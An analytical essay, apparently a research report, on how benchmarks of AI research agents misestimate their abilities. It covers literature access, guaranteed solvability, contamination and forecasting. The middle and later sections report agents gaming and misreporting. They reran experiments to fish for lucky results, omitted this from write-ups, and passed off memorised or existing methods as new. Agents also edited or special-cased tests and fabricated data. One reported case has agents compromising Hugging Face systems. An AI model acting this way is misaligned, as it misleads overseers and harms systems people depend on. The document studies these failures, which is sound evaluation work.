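Closing the web lowers the absolute score because it removes something that helps with the work. Its effect on the comparison between the AI and the human depends on which of them gains more from the literature. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that access to the literature raises the AI's success rate from 0.5 to 0.8 and the human's from 0.5 to 0.6. A test without the literature would show them as equal, although the AI would succeed 1.33 times as often as the human in real research. If the gains were swapped, the AI would succeed only 0.75 times as often, and the test would still show them as equal.

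The result also depends on which humans the evaluator compares the agent with. In the first version of the example, an agent without the literature would score 0.83 (0.5 ÷ 0.6) against people who have it, although it would beat them if it had the literature too. AIRS-Bench makes a roughly similar comparison, since it measures agents with limited time and hardware against published records set by researchers without those limits.

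METR's comparison is also biased in the other direction, toward overstating what agents can do, because its task times come mostly from contractors. The contractors lacked the inside knowledge that made the maintainers much faster on METR's own software issues. An agent that matches the contractors can therefore be far behind the insiders it would have to replace.

The table applies this reasoning to the four departures, before any experimental evidence.

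| Departure | What the test removes | Absolute score | Score relative to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No literature | A resource | Too low | Too low if agents gain more from reading than people do |
| Guaranteed feasibility | The decision whether to continue | Too high | Too high if agents make that decision worse than people |
| Invented or shrunken domains | Useful experience, but also the cost of experiments | Could go either way | Too low if agents depend more on experience, too high if they gain more from cheap experiments |
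| Clean, self-contained scoring | Choosing, judging and finding out context | Too high | Too high if agents are worse than people at these |

### Training on whatever can be graded

In a note that METR published in January 2026, Thomas Kwa, a main author of the time-horizon paper, gave a reason to expect almost any automatically scored task to overestimate real-world performance. Laboratories train models extensively by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. If an evaluator can score a task automatically, a laboratory can train on tasks like it. To avoid overestimates, the evaluator would have to build a more realistic setting than the laboratories have built for training, which Kwa thinks is hard.

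Keeping a task private prevents the model from recalling its solution, but the model may still have practised on many other tasks with the same structure: a starting script, a time limit and a number to improve. Real research has much less of that structure, so the practice helps less there. This is another case of what Messick calls irrelevant easiness, but here it comes from familiarity with the format of the task instead of its solution.

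How much this inflates scores depends on how well the practice transfers. If learning to improve a validation loss also teaches a model to choose good questions, the gap could be small, and Kwa gives no estimate of it. Laboratories can also use language models as judges in training, which would let models practise work that no simple program can score. That would narrow the gap, but it would also make tests that use such judges easier to practise for.

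An invented domain provides some protection, because laboratories are less likely to have trained models on a made-up grammar or a ban on division. It doesn't protect against training on the task format, so an agent that finds the rules strange may still know exactly how to use a scoring script.

### Reasons to expect underestimates

Scores on artificial tasks may understate how well an agent would do on ordinary language models, most obviously because the artificial tasks have no literature to draw on. The unfamiliar setting is another reason. An agent that has absorbed thousands of papers about ordinary models can use little of that knowledge on an artificial problem, and it spends part of its time learning the rules. That difficulty is irrelevant if the aim is to predict performance on ordinary models. Bean and colleagues found a more mundane version of it in 21.1% of the benchmarks they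 reviewed, which required output in specific formats that can be hard for a model to produce.

Evaluators may also get worse performance from a model than its users would. Elicitation means finding the prompts, tools and supporting software that make a model perform best. Kwa and colleagues spent two to three engineer-weeks on elicitation for o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and used the same setup with minor changes for nearly all the other models. They call their results a reasonable lower bound. A company that depends on an agent every day would probably put in more effort.

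Budgets were small too. More than 80% of the successful runs cost under a tenth of what it would have cost to hire a human expert at about $144 an hour. An evaluator could spend the difference on several attempts and keep the best one. Allowing longer runs would have achieved less, since most of the models stopped improving well before reaching their limits. Neither problem has much to do with contamination, and an evaluator with more money could reduce both without changing the tasks.

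The choice of tasks and human comparisons can also make models look less capable than they are. In his note for METR, Kwa says that benchmark developers mostly write tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in a year or two, which leaves out many things that models already do well. METR also bases its task times mainly on people who succeeded, not on those who struggled for hours and gave up. This makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, which in turn shortens the measured time horizons of models that complete them. On RE-Bench, the human participants could use AI tools, which may have raised the score that agents had to match.

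For absolute success rates, the arguments for overestimation seem stronger, because a success rate can't exceed 100%, which limits how much it can be underestimated. If an agent got the literature, better tools and a larger budget, it could at most double a success rate of 50%, or add 10 percentage points to one of 90%. There is no similar limit on the factor by which the missing stages can reduce the success rate, and in the invented example they cut the AI's success rate to less than a sixth of its execution score. This reasoning doesn't apply to open-ended scores such as a validation loss, where there may be much room for improvement, or to comparisons with people.

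### Errors of level and errors of trend

Many people use these tests to forecast when AI systems will be able to do a given kind of work, and some large errors matter surprisingly little for that purpose. If a model's time horizon is $h$ and horizons double every $D$ days, the wait until a horizon of $H$ is

$$T = D \times \log_2 (H / h)$$

Kwa and colleagues estimate when AI will reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours), starting from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and assuming a doubling time of 218 days. That takes eight doublings, or 4.8 years from o1's release. If o1's true horizon were half as long, one more doubling would add 0.6 years. Even if the horizon estimate were ten times too high, the delay would be only about two years. If the doubling time were twice as long, the delay would be 4.8 years.

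So a constant bias is tolerable in a forecast, though not in a decision about what to delegate to an agent today. Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the bias isn't constant. Specialists might do the long tasks much faster than METR's contractors did, while nobody can do the very short ones much faster. If so, METR has overstated the lengths of the long tasks, and horizons have grown more slowly than they appear to have.

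Witkin also suspects uneven contamination, because some of METR's tasks derive from public problems. Of the 35 HCAST task families he could identify in the time-horizon suite, 11 consisted of tasks with public solutions, and another ten consisted of public tasks without public solutions. This would distort the trend if newer models had memorised more of the solutions than older ones, but he doesn't show that they had.

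The size of the stretching effect is easy to estimate. METR's tasks differ in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. METR found that its contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. If the human times are right for the shortest tasks and five times too long for the longest, with the error growing steadily in between, the true range is 2.3 doublings smaller, or 11 doublings, and the doubling time rises from 218 days to about 264. If the times for the longest tasks are 18 times too long, it rises to about 318. Growth would still be fast with an error of this sort, though Witkin is right that the trend could be wrong. In his note for METR, Kwa also argues that the wide range of task lengths protects the long-run trend. He is less confident about the apparent acceleration in 2025, because most of the longest tasks have only estimated times.

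Kwa's argument about training may be a stronger reason to doubt the trend. If laboratories keep adding gradable tasks to their training, the gap between test scores and ability at real research could widen with every generation of models, and the measured trend would be too steep. Kwa and colleagues found that models improved at similar rates on messier and tidier tasks. But a program scored every task in both groups, so the comparison can't show whether models improve more slowly on work that no program can score.

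## Experiments on access to literature and prior knowledge

Removing web access should lower an agent's score, but the size of the drop depends on how the agent would have used the papers. An experimenter can test this by running the same task under three conditions: with the key idea unavailable, with the idea already in the model's memory, and with the paper included in the instructions.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports early results on a single problem from InnovationEval, a test by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The agents tried to match an improvement that human researchers had recently made to the training of language models.

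### The method the agents had to match

A common rule for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program scores a model's repeated attempts at a problem, is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). If $r_i$ is 1 when attempt *i* passes and 0 when it fails, and $\bar r$ is the average over all attempts at the problem, then

$$\text{credit}_i = r_i - \bar r$$

Suppose two of eight attempts pass. The average is 0.25, so each passing attempt gets a credit of 0.75 and each failing one gets −0.25. Training makes everything in the passing attempts more likely and everything in the failing ones less likely. If one bad line makes a long program fail, its good lines therefore lose credit too. If all eight attempts fail, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing.

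A failed program usually produces an error message, which GRPO ignores. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, found a way to use it. Their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has four steps:

1. The model writes an attempt, and the checking program returns feedback, such as a division by zero on line 73.
2. The same model reads the problem again together with the feedback. It doesn't write a new attempt. It only computes how likely it would now be to write each token (a word or part of a word) of the old one.
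3. Each token gets its own credit, which compares the two probabilities:

$$\text{credit} = \log \frac{p_{\text{with feedback}}}{p_{\text{without feedback}}}$$

4. Training moves the model toward the probabilities it gave with the feedback in view.

If the model gave a token a probability of 0.6 and lowers this to 0.1 after seeing the error, the credit is log(0.1/0.6), or about −1.8. Tokens that the feedback doesn't affect get roughly zero, so most of the negative credit goes to the faulty line. Ordinary distillation trains a model to imitate a stronger one, whereas SDPO trains it to imitate its own predictions after it has seen the feedback. When the checker gives no message, a successful attempt at the same problem can be used instead.

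On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of competitive programming problems, Hübotter and colleagues used SDPO to raise an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO. After five hours of training on biology questions, however, GRPO was about three points ahead for both models they tried. SDPO also needed two refinements to train stably: the feedback-reading copy of the model has to change slowly, and a symmetric measure of the difference between the two sets of probabilities works better than the usual one.

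### Results without the paper

Owen and Bye gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol a codebase, a strong existing method to beat and 3,000 GPU-hours each, and asked them for a novel training technique. A sandbox kept the agents off the internet, and neither model had seen the SDPO paper in training. The agents had to think of ideas, implement them, analyse the results and decide when to stop.

The budget equals eight chips running for about 16 days. One of Hübotter and colleagues' science experiments took about six hours on four chips, so on similar hardware the agents could have done roughly 125 runs of that size. This is a large budget for an agent benchmark, where one chip for a day is common.

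On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its technique made training considerably slower, so any comparison that ignores time overstates its improvement. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of the technique, the figure fell to 15%. The model seems to have copied even that part from earlier methods it had access to. Fable 5 achieved no improvement.

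Both agents reported more than this. When they struggled to make progress, they reran nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually make a useless technique look good. Their transcripts show that they knew this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model during training), but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. Both agents also presented existing ideas as new.

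Fishing for the best of several runs can produce an apparent gain by chance. Suppose that identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one point (an invented figure). The best of ten will then be about 1.5 points above the average. SDPO's gain on LiveCodeBench was 7.6 points, so luck alone could produce a gain equal to a fifth of that, which is more than the 15% that Sol legitimately achieved.

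A stricter scoring rule prevents most of this. In its training-speed contest, Prime Intellect accepts a record only if the average loss over eight runs with fixed random seeds beats the target by a margin that would occur by chance about once in a thousand tries. It added such constraints after agents in earlier contests passed the statistical test by abusing the number of samples. InnovationEval's figures are usable only because its researchers read the submissions and removed the inflated part.

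The standard was also demanding, because Owen and Bye chose a paper that had already succeeded. They don't report how often human researchers with the same budget would come up with something as good, and most human attempts to beat GRPO probably fail too.

### Results with the paper in memory or in hand

While Epoch was finishing its report, companies released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. These models showed signs of having memorised its details, so they could in principle skip the search for an idea.

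GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO. It searched the starting code for the method's name but never mentioned SDPO in its account of its work, and Owen and Bye attribute most of its score to memory. Claude Fable 5.1 also began to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative experiments. It presented another change as its main contribution, though that change had little effect on the score. In a separate experiment, Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the full text of the paper. None of these agents matched the original result.

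If the agents had lacked only the idea, access to the paper should have closed most of the gap. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas, not just having them, is still a bottleneck. That seems right for these models, and it fits the multi-stage picture of research, in which a perfect score for choosing an idea can't make up for a low score for executing it.

There are reasons not to rely too heavily on this result, though. The instructions asked for a novel technique, so a model that recognised SDPO had some reason to avoid or disguise it. Fable 5.1 may also have remembered the general idea but not the two refinements for stability. And because SDPO loses to GRPO on some data even in its inventors' own experiments, a correct implementation could easily have produced a discouraging early result. Fable 5.1 may have implemented the method adequately, then misjudged the evidence and given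 up too soon, which is hard to distinguish from a coding failure from outside.

The sample is also very small, with one target paper and a few runs. Prime Intellect found that two runs of the same model with the same tools differed by about 54 training steps after a day, or 8% of the gap between its baseline and the human record. If InnovationEval is similarly noisy, its ranking of the agents means little. The finding that no agent matched SDPO under any of the three conditions is more reliable.

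AI systems do better in experiments that isolate one part of execution. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models fixed research problems and had each design experiments and interpret the results, while a separate coding agent did the implementation. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the best human expert on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). So a leading model can choose good experiments once it has a problem and a reliable coder. This is compatible with the results of InnovationEval, whose agents were older and had to do everything themselves, with a much larger budget than TasteVal's maximum of 40 GPU-hours. But it suggests that "execution" covers several skills, and that AI systems are already strong at some of them.

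### Agents with and without search

Putting a paper in the instructions gives an agent unusually easy access to the literature, since it normally has to find what it needs. An experimenter could measure what searching adds by running the same agent with search on and off, but the available comparisons nearly always change something else as well.

Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *MLE-STAR*, built an agent for Kaggle contests that starts with a web search. It retrieves four suitable models with example code, tests them and merges the best into a first solution. Then it repeatedly finds the part of the program that matters most and tries to improve it. The comparison agent, AIDE, relies on what its language model already knows. Both ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash and attempted 22 contests from MLE-bench three times each:

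| Agent | Contests with a medal |
|---|---|
| AIDE, no search | 25.8% |
| MLE-STAR, without combining several solutions | 37.9% |
| MLE-STAR, complete | 43.9% |

The second row is the fairer comparison, since combining solutions has nothing to do with search. But the 12-point difference still includes the method of refinement and some extra checks for errors, so it isn't a measurement of search alone. It is also imprecise. The standard errors of the two scores are 5.4 and 6.0 points. If the scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is

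$$\sqrt{5.4^2 + 6.0^2} \approx 8.1$$

and the difference is only about 1.5 times that. (Both agents attempted the same contests, so a paired comparison might be more precise.)

The agents' choices of model are more informative than their medal counts. For image contests, AIDE mostly picked ResNet, a design from 2015, while MLE-STAR mostly picked newer and stronger ones such as EfficientNet and the vision transformer. Nam and colleagues also saw language models propose logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method, for classifying toxic comments. Gemini 2.0 Flash's training data almost certainly described better options. Search therefore appears to have helped partly by bringing up methods the model had already been trained on when they were useful. A stronger model might need less of this help.

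MLE-STAR's search missed RealMLP, a newer model, but the agent readily incorporated it once a person added a description. Because the contests are public, a search for models could also lead to discussions of the contest itself. Nam and colleagues had a language model compare the agent's solutions with Kaggle discussions and concluded that the solutions were sufficiently novel.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes another comparison, with newer models. For two weeks in May, agents running GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 competed with people to reduce the number of training steps, and the agents knew the human records. Both set new records, and Claude reached 2,930 steps when the human best was 2,990. Bakouch (2026), in *the era of (auto) research*, reports that people overtook the agents shortly before the release, so the company gave the agents all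 the recent human records and told them to improve on those, which worked.

In August, GPT-5.5 tried the contest again without the internet and reduced a tuned baseline from 3,290 steps to 3,234. That run also lasted about a day, while the May agents used some 14,000 GPU-hours between them, but most of the difference in results probably comes from the starting point. An agent that can read the record files starts with months of other people's work. In May, Claude improved on the human record by 60 steps. GPT-5.5 saved about as many in August, but from a much slower baseline, where improvements are presumably easier to find.

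So access to previous work can greatly improve the final result without revealing much about what the agent contributed. A test of whether agents can invent methods has to exclude the gains that come from previous work from its score.

Access to earlier work may even discourage invention. Prime Intellect suspected that its earlier agents had focused too much on other contestants' proposals. In a few trials with a paper-search tool, it found the models slightly more creative without access. The company gives no figures, and none of its offline runs produced a fundamentally new method either. Offline agents did even worse in NanoGPT-Bench, which Prime Intellect cites. They had about 2.7 days and recovered less than 10% of the progress that people had made in five months.

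### Ways to allow some of the literature

An agent with full web access can sometimes download the answer to a research task. One task in Vals AI's *rsi index* is scored in bits per byte, where lower is better, against an existing compression program that reaches 1.2435. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 1.2505 in 24 hours on a single chip in a sandbox without internet access. With access, an agent might have just downloaded the program. Evaluators have three main ways to provide the literature while withholding the answer, but each can leak the answer.

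**Blocking addresses.** The evaluator lists every page that contains the solution, such as the authors' repository and known replications. A filter then blocks those pages, or, as in PaperBench, someone checks the logs afterwards for visits to them. Everything else stays open, including documentation, tutorials and unrelated papers.

The blocklist covers only the pages its author knows about. Someone may copy the repository, translate the paper or explain the method in a blog post, and a search engine may show the sentence that gives away the answer in its results, without the agent opening any page. The number of pages to block also grows with time. Anyone who reran InnovationEval today with a blocklist would have to include Epoch's own report, which names SDPO as the answer. Checking the logs doesn't solve this, because it catches only visits to pages on the list.

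**Limiting retrieval by date.** Here the evaluator builds a library and hides whatever appeared after the project began. AstaBench limits its paper search in this way. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), which tests whether agents can find the papers that inspired a later one, works as follows:

1. The test takes a research question from a published paper, the source paper.
2. For that question, it removes every paper in its collection that came out after the source paper.
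3. The agent sends searches to the remaining collection, and each search returns ten papers. The agent can read titles and abstracts but has no web access.
4. The language model behind the agent has a knowledge cutoff earlier than any of the source papers, so it shouldn't remember the answer either.

For InnovationEval, a library that ended in December 2025 would have excluded SDPO, which appeared in January 2026, but kept GRPO and the earlier distillation work that Hübotter and colleagues built on. Such a library would have reproduced their position more fairly.

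A date limit leaks when a document contains text newer than its listed date. Authors revise papers, and a library that stores the latest version under the original date can contain ideas from years later. Web pages are worse, because their owners edit them without notice. Work similar to the answer may also have appeared before the cutoff, although the human researchers could have read it too. Leaks through the wording of the question are harder to fix, because the person who writes it usually knows the solution. Describing a problem as "learning from error messages", for example, would have given away much of SDPO.

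*ScholarCatalyst* avoids some of these leaks by showing only abstracts, but an abstract would be little help to an engineer who needs working code or the right learning rate. A low score for its most elaborate agent, which is modelled on commercial deep research tools, can also partly reflect refusals instead of poor searching. A language model declined a request on 95 of that agent's 894 questions, which could cut a search short or leave the agent without a final synthesis.

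An evaluator can pick a paper that appeared after the model's training data ends, check that the model shows no knowledge of it, and withhold it. InnovationEval did this and also blocked web access. Evaluators can also use work that isn't public yet. Shadow evaluations give agents the question from an unpublished paper and can allow web access.

Reported cutoffs are approximate, since companies may add newer text later in training. Research groups also pursue similar ideas at the same time, so a model may know a method under another name. The protection is also brief, as the SDPO paper was about nine months old when Owen and Bye published, and two leading models already showed signs of knowing it.

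This makes trends in scores hard to interpret. If the same task stays in use, each new generation of models has been trained on more of the relevant literature, and scores rise even when research ability doesn't. Prime Intellect's models also had different training cutoffs, so they weren't on equal terms even without web access. An evaluator can replace the target every few months, but then has to show that the new one is as hard as the old.

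Some builders give agents experience on related tasks instead of papers. *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* (2026) describes ML-Master 2.0, an agent that prepared for MLE-bench on 407 Kaggle contests, chosen to exclude those in the test. People get good at Kaggle in a similar way, but this preparation can leak information about the test if one of the 407 contests uses similar data to a test contest or has the same winning trick.

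### Whether people or AI systems lose more

None of these experiments tests people without access to the literature, so they cannot establish whether withholding it handicaps AI systems more than people. That would require scores for both agents and people, each with and without access. The available evidence covers only the effect on agents, and it is mixed.

For problems whose useful ideas are a few years old, losing web access probably hurts an agent less than a person, because the agent has been trained on far more papers than anyone could read. All the winning techniques in Prime Intellect's offline runs resembled published ones. A human engineer working offline would struggle to recall the exact form of a dozen optimisers and would soon need the documentation.

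Without web access, a model can't use work that appeared after its training ended, whereas a researcher in the field still knows about new methods from colleagues. Machine learning moves quickly enough for a gap of six months to matter, as the speed contest shows.

Current agents may also be poor at using a library. *TaxoBench* (2026) asked seven deep research agents to find the papers that experts cite on a topic. The best, running on OpenAI's o3, found only 20.9% of them. At least 70% of the papers on each agent's list were ones the experts hadn't cited. Three newer agents did little better in a repeat test, finding at most 25.1%, and the improvement came mainly from returning longer lists.

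A research project doesn't usually require finding most of a field's papers, since one good paper may be enough. But an agent that misses most of the relevant work will often miss that paper too. MLE-STAR's failure to retrieve RealMLP is a small example. Fable 5 had exactly the right paper in its SDPO run and still fell short, which suggests that finding the right paper isn't always enough.

The choice of human comparison probably matters more than any of this. InnovationEval withheld the literature only from the agents. Hübotter and colleagues, a team of 11, could read everything in print, and one of their refinements for stability matches a finding from earlier work on distillation. This difference in access seems to understate the agents' ability only modestly, since even an agent given the team's paper didn't match the team. The understatement was probably much larger in the speed contest,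 where the agents lacked working code that they could have built on directly.

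## Tasks known to be solvable and tasks that may not be

Prime Intellect's offline agents couldn't read papers, but they had the assurance that people had already found a better method. Researchers rarely have that assurance at the start of a project. Most benchmark builders give it to agents, openly or by implication, so the agents don't have to decide whether to carry on, which is one of the harder decisions in research.

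### What a reference solution tells an agent

An agent that knows a reference solution exists can infer that an improvement is possible, that the method that achieves it fits the budget, and that the chosen metric will detect it. In an ordinary project, any of these can be false. A new optimiser may be no better than the old one. Its advantage may appear only at a scale the laboratory can't afford, or may be smaller than the difference between two runs with identical settings.

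Garikaparthi and colleagues checked all of this directly for ResearchGym. They put each paper's withheld method back into the stripped repository and got close to the published scores. This check covers only running the method. Discovering it probably took the original researchers much longer than the 24 hours the agents get.

To find tasks known to be solvable, benchmark builders look for problems that someone has already solved. Leading conferences had selected all 1,387 of ResearchGym's candidate papers as highlights, spotlights or talks in 2025. People who tried the same problems and failed mostly published nothing, so their projects were not among the candidates.

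This selection also favours gains that are easy to find. Suppose that half of all real gains turn up in 20% of experiments and the other half in only 2%, and that researchers try ten experiments on each project. They find 89% of the easy gains and 18% of the hard ones. Easy gains then make up 83% of the successes from which a builder can choose, although they were only half of what there was to find. (These numbers are invented.)

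Some scoring rules don't work for problems on which everyone failed. MLRC-Bench's scale, for example, runs from the baseline to the top human entry, so it is meaningless if no human entrant beat the baseline.

### The decision to give up

Suppose a researcher believes that a gain exists with probability *q*, and that each experiment finds an existing gain with probability *p*. If there is a gain, *n* experiments in a row miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. If there isn't, they are certain to fail. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a gain exists after *n* failures is

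$$\frac{q(1-p)^n}{q(1-p)^n + 1 - q}$$

The table starts from *q* = 0.3.

| Failed experiments | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.02 | With a guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 1 |

After ten failures, a capable researcher (*p* = 0.1) has good reason to doubt the project, but a weak one (*p* = 0.02) has learned very little, because their experiments would probably have failed even if the project were sound. When a task is guaranteed to be solvable, failures are never a reason to doubt the project. They only mean that the agent hasn't found the right approach yet.

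When the researcher should stop depends on how much a gain is worth. If a gain is worth 50 experiments, the next experiment is worth running as long as the probability that a gain is possible, times 0.1, times 50, is above 1. This holds while the probability is above 0.2, so the researcher should give up after the sixth failure. If a gain is guaranteed to be possible, the product is always 5, and the researcher should continue until the budget runs out.

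A benchmark of guaranteed tasks can therefore rank agents in the wrong order. For example, two agents might each have a 10% chance per experiment of finding a gain where one exists. One gives up on a project after 40 failed experiments and the other after six. On guaranteed tasks, the persistent agent succeeds 99% of the time and the other 47%. But if only 30% of real projects contain a gain, the persistent agent spends 40 experiments on each of the rest, and finds about 1.0 gains per 100 experiments compared with the other's 2.5. If setting up a project takes as much compute as five experiments, the rates become 0.8 and 1.3, so a laboratory short of chips would still do better with the agent that scores lower on the benchmark.

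This model is crude. Researchers learn from failed experiments what to try next, so *p* can rise during a project, and nobody knows *q* precisely. But in any reasonable version, the decision would depend on the chance that there is nothing to find, and a guarantee that the task is solvable removes that chance.

A task known to be solvable still tests whether an agent can drop a bad approach, but it can't test whether the agent would drop the research question itself or report convincingly that there was no gain to find.

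### Scores on tasks with a known solution

Guaranteeing that research tasks are solvable hasn't made them easy. ResearchGym has five tasks with 39 sub-tasks, most of which involve applying the agent's method to another dataset or setting. Garikaparthi and colleagues gave an agent running GPT-5 three attempts at each task. The agent beat the baseline in only one of the 15 runs and produced valid results for 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average.

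The one successful run also beat the human solution on the average of two measures, but it was ahead on only one of them. The task was to identify which parts of a time series lead a model to its prediction. The agent used a different idea from the paper's and tracked its experiments more carefully than in other runs. It scored 0.589 on the first measure, against 0.463 for the published method. On the second, its best score was 0.525, below both the published method (0.602) and the baseline (0.573).

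More time didn't help. Most runs stopped improving after about nine hours, and when Garikaparthi and colleagues extended the best run on each task by 12 hours, the agent used most of the extra time for retries. They also gave the agent a short description of the withheld idea, but none of those runs beat its baseline. Similarly, having the SDPO paper didn't close the gap in InnovationEval.

The agents were poor at dropping bad approaches. In one task, a model had to learn new classes of images without forgetting old ones, and more than 20 runs all combined the same two techniques under different names. In another run, the training crashed and its log stopped updating at 12:57. The agent checked the log at least six times that evening and noticed that the timestamp hadn't changed, but decided that the output was probably delayed.

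On MLRC-Bench, the best agent that Zhang and colleagues tested closed an average of 9.3% of the gap between the baseline and the top human entry, counting the best of eight attempts at each competition. Most of that came from a single competition on rainfall prediction, where it closed 43.1% of the gap, compared with an average of 3.7% on the other six. When the team gave GPT-4o ideas from leading papers and top entrants, its average fell from 5.4% to 3.5%. With only seven competitions, the drop may well be noise, but it provides no evidence that the agent lacked only good ideas.

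These results come from models released in 2024 and 2025, and current models would probably score much higher. The results still show that an agent may be unable to solve a task even when the task is solvable and the agent has good reason to think so.

### Open problems without an answer key

Lee and colleagues removed the guarantee in *Into the Unknown*, whose 15 follow-up projects have no known solution. They score the work as follows:

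1. The scientist states in advance what a successful follow-up must establish. For one project on simulating metals, the strongest target was to match an established method's accuracy with at most half of its training data on the harder configurations.
2. A language model turns these conditions into a task description and detailed checklists, which the scientists correct. They made 112 edits across the 15 problems.
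3. The agent receives the original paper with its code and data, and it can see every condition. It submits a new paper with code and logs.
4. GPT-6 Astra grades the submission four times. A submission is valid only if it passes every item on integrity (is the work honest?), completeness (is everything there?) and sufficiency (does it meet the scientist's standard?).

None of the 135 submissions from nine agents was valid, and 114 failed the integrity check, usually because the paper didn't match the code or its numbers contradicted the recorded results. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 11 of its 15 submissions passing the integrity check, though only one of those was also complete.

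The all-or-nothing rule explains part of this. GPT-6 Astra passed 97.8% of the integrity items and 83.6% of the others. Across all agents, 128 submissions lacked required files or records, such as a plan timestamped before the evaluation, and 83 missed scientific targets. The records matter for checking the work, but a human supervisor would probably just ask for a missing file.

The integrity results also depend on the judge. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had a second AI judge grade 30 of the submissions, and it passed twice as many as the first. They also checked 256 numerical claims by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, metric or run. Most cases therefore seem to be careless reporting rather than invention, though either would mislead a reader. They also cite an automated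 check of human-written psychology papers that found inconsistent statistics in about half of them.

The expert check is more reassuring. Scientists read three anonymous submissions each, and the automated grading matched all 41 of their judgements on whether a submission had met its goal. Agreement on overall scientific quality was lower, averaging 69% on the criticisms that the checklists covered.

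When a problem is open, giving up is a real option for the agent, but the evaluator cannot tell whether it was the right one. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 submissions and found "insufficient backtracking" in 34, meaning the agent recognised an unmet requirement and wrote it up as a limitation instead of trying to fix it. On the metals project, GPT-5.6 Sol made substantial attempts to improve its method, missed the data target, did worse than the established method on all three additional metals, and then acknowledged this in its paper.

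Lee and colleagues object to Sol's decision to stop, not to its negative finding. Sol may have stopped too early, but it may also have been right to stop, since nobody had shown that the targets were reachable. The sufficiency check would fail an honest negative result in either case. The exploratory problems are fairer in this respect. For example, when the question is how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate, a low figure is as good an answer as a high one.

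In some fields evaluators can avoid this difficulty. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) uses unsolved questions in theoretical mathematics and physics that have comparatively clear procedures for checking a solution, and several AI judges review each argument. Machine learning has no similarly clear procedure for checking a null result. A failed search for a better optimiser is evidence that none exists only to the extent that the search was good.

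### Tasks that no agent can complete honestly

Other experimenters avoid uncertainty about whether a task can be solved by making it impossible. The correct response is then to report that it can't be done, and any apparent success must come from a shortcut.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests in two existing coding benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench (bugs in real software), to contradict the written specification. For example, if the specification implies that a function returns 4, a changed test might require 5. The agents were told to follow the specification, to stop if the tests were wrong, and not to modify the tests.

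GPT-5 nevertheless passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one test was wrong, and 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of the simpler LiveCodeBench problems with one wrong test. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised the test and returned the output needed to pass, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison was true.

Much of this depended on the setup. Agents had instructions to stop, but the program running them kept reporting failed tests and prompting them to try again. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end the session by flagging the task for a human, GPT-5's rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. The prompt's wording also mattered, with GPT-5's rate on contradictory LiveCodeBench problems at 92% under a loose prompt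 and 1% under the strictest one.

Letting an agent quit doesn't always prevent misconduct. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) contains 33 research scenarios in which admitting failure is the only correct response, and the agent can quit at any point with an explanation. Human annotators found misconduct in 36 of 231 runs by seven models. When runs that were merely unsound are included, 34.2% of all runs had problems.

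The worst scenarios involved missing data. In one, the data file contained nine column headings and no rows. Claude reported loading 2,400 rows, gave average vibration and temperature readings for machines that didn't exist, and recommended a maintenance schedule. All seven models made up data in such scenarios, though some disclosed it. When Yang and colleagues removed the instructions that pressed the agent to finish, undisclosed fabrication fell from 20.6% to 3.2%, but the models made up data just as often.

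Yang and colleagues blame training that rewards models for producing output but not for withholding it. They didn't test this explanation, but it is plausible. It fits Kwa's point that laboratories train on whatever a program can grade, since most such tasks presumably have solutions.

The same habit can do damage outside a test. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes a reported case in which agents given tasks that were impossible under their configuration looked for workarounds and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a major platform for AI models.

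### Stopping on the evidence

An empty file or a contradictory test is easy to notice. A researcher with a fruitless idea sees only one disappointing experiment after another, and has to decide when the results justify stopping. Experiments with impossible tasks therefore test honesty more than this kind of judgement.

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) came closer, although it used factual questions, not research. Its agents had eight actions to search a small collection of documents and answer. In some runs the search tool returned only irrelevant text. The seven agents called these results useless 97–100% of the time, but most kept searching. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven answered at most 7% of questions.

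Stopping would often have helped. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered only one of them unprompted, but when the experimenters forced it to answer from memory, it was right on 114.

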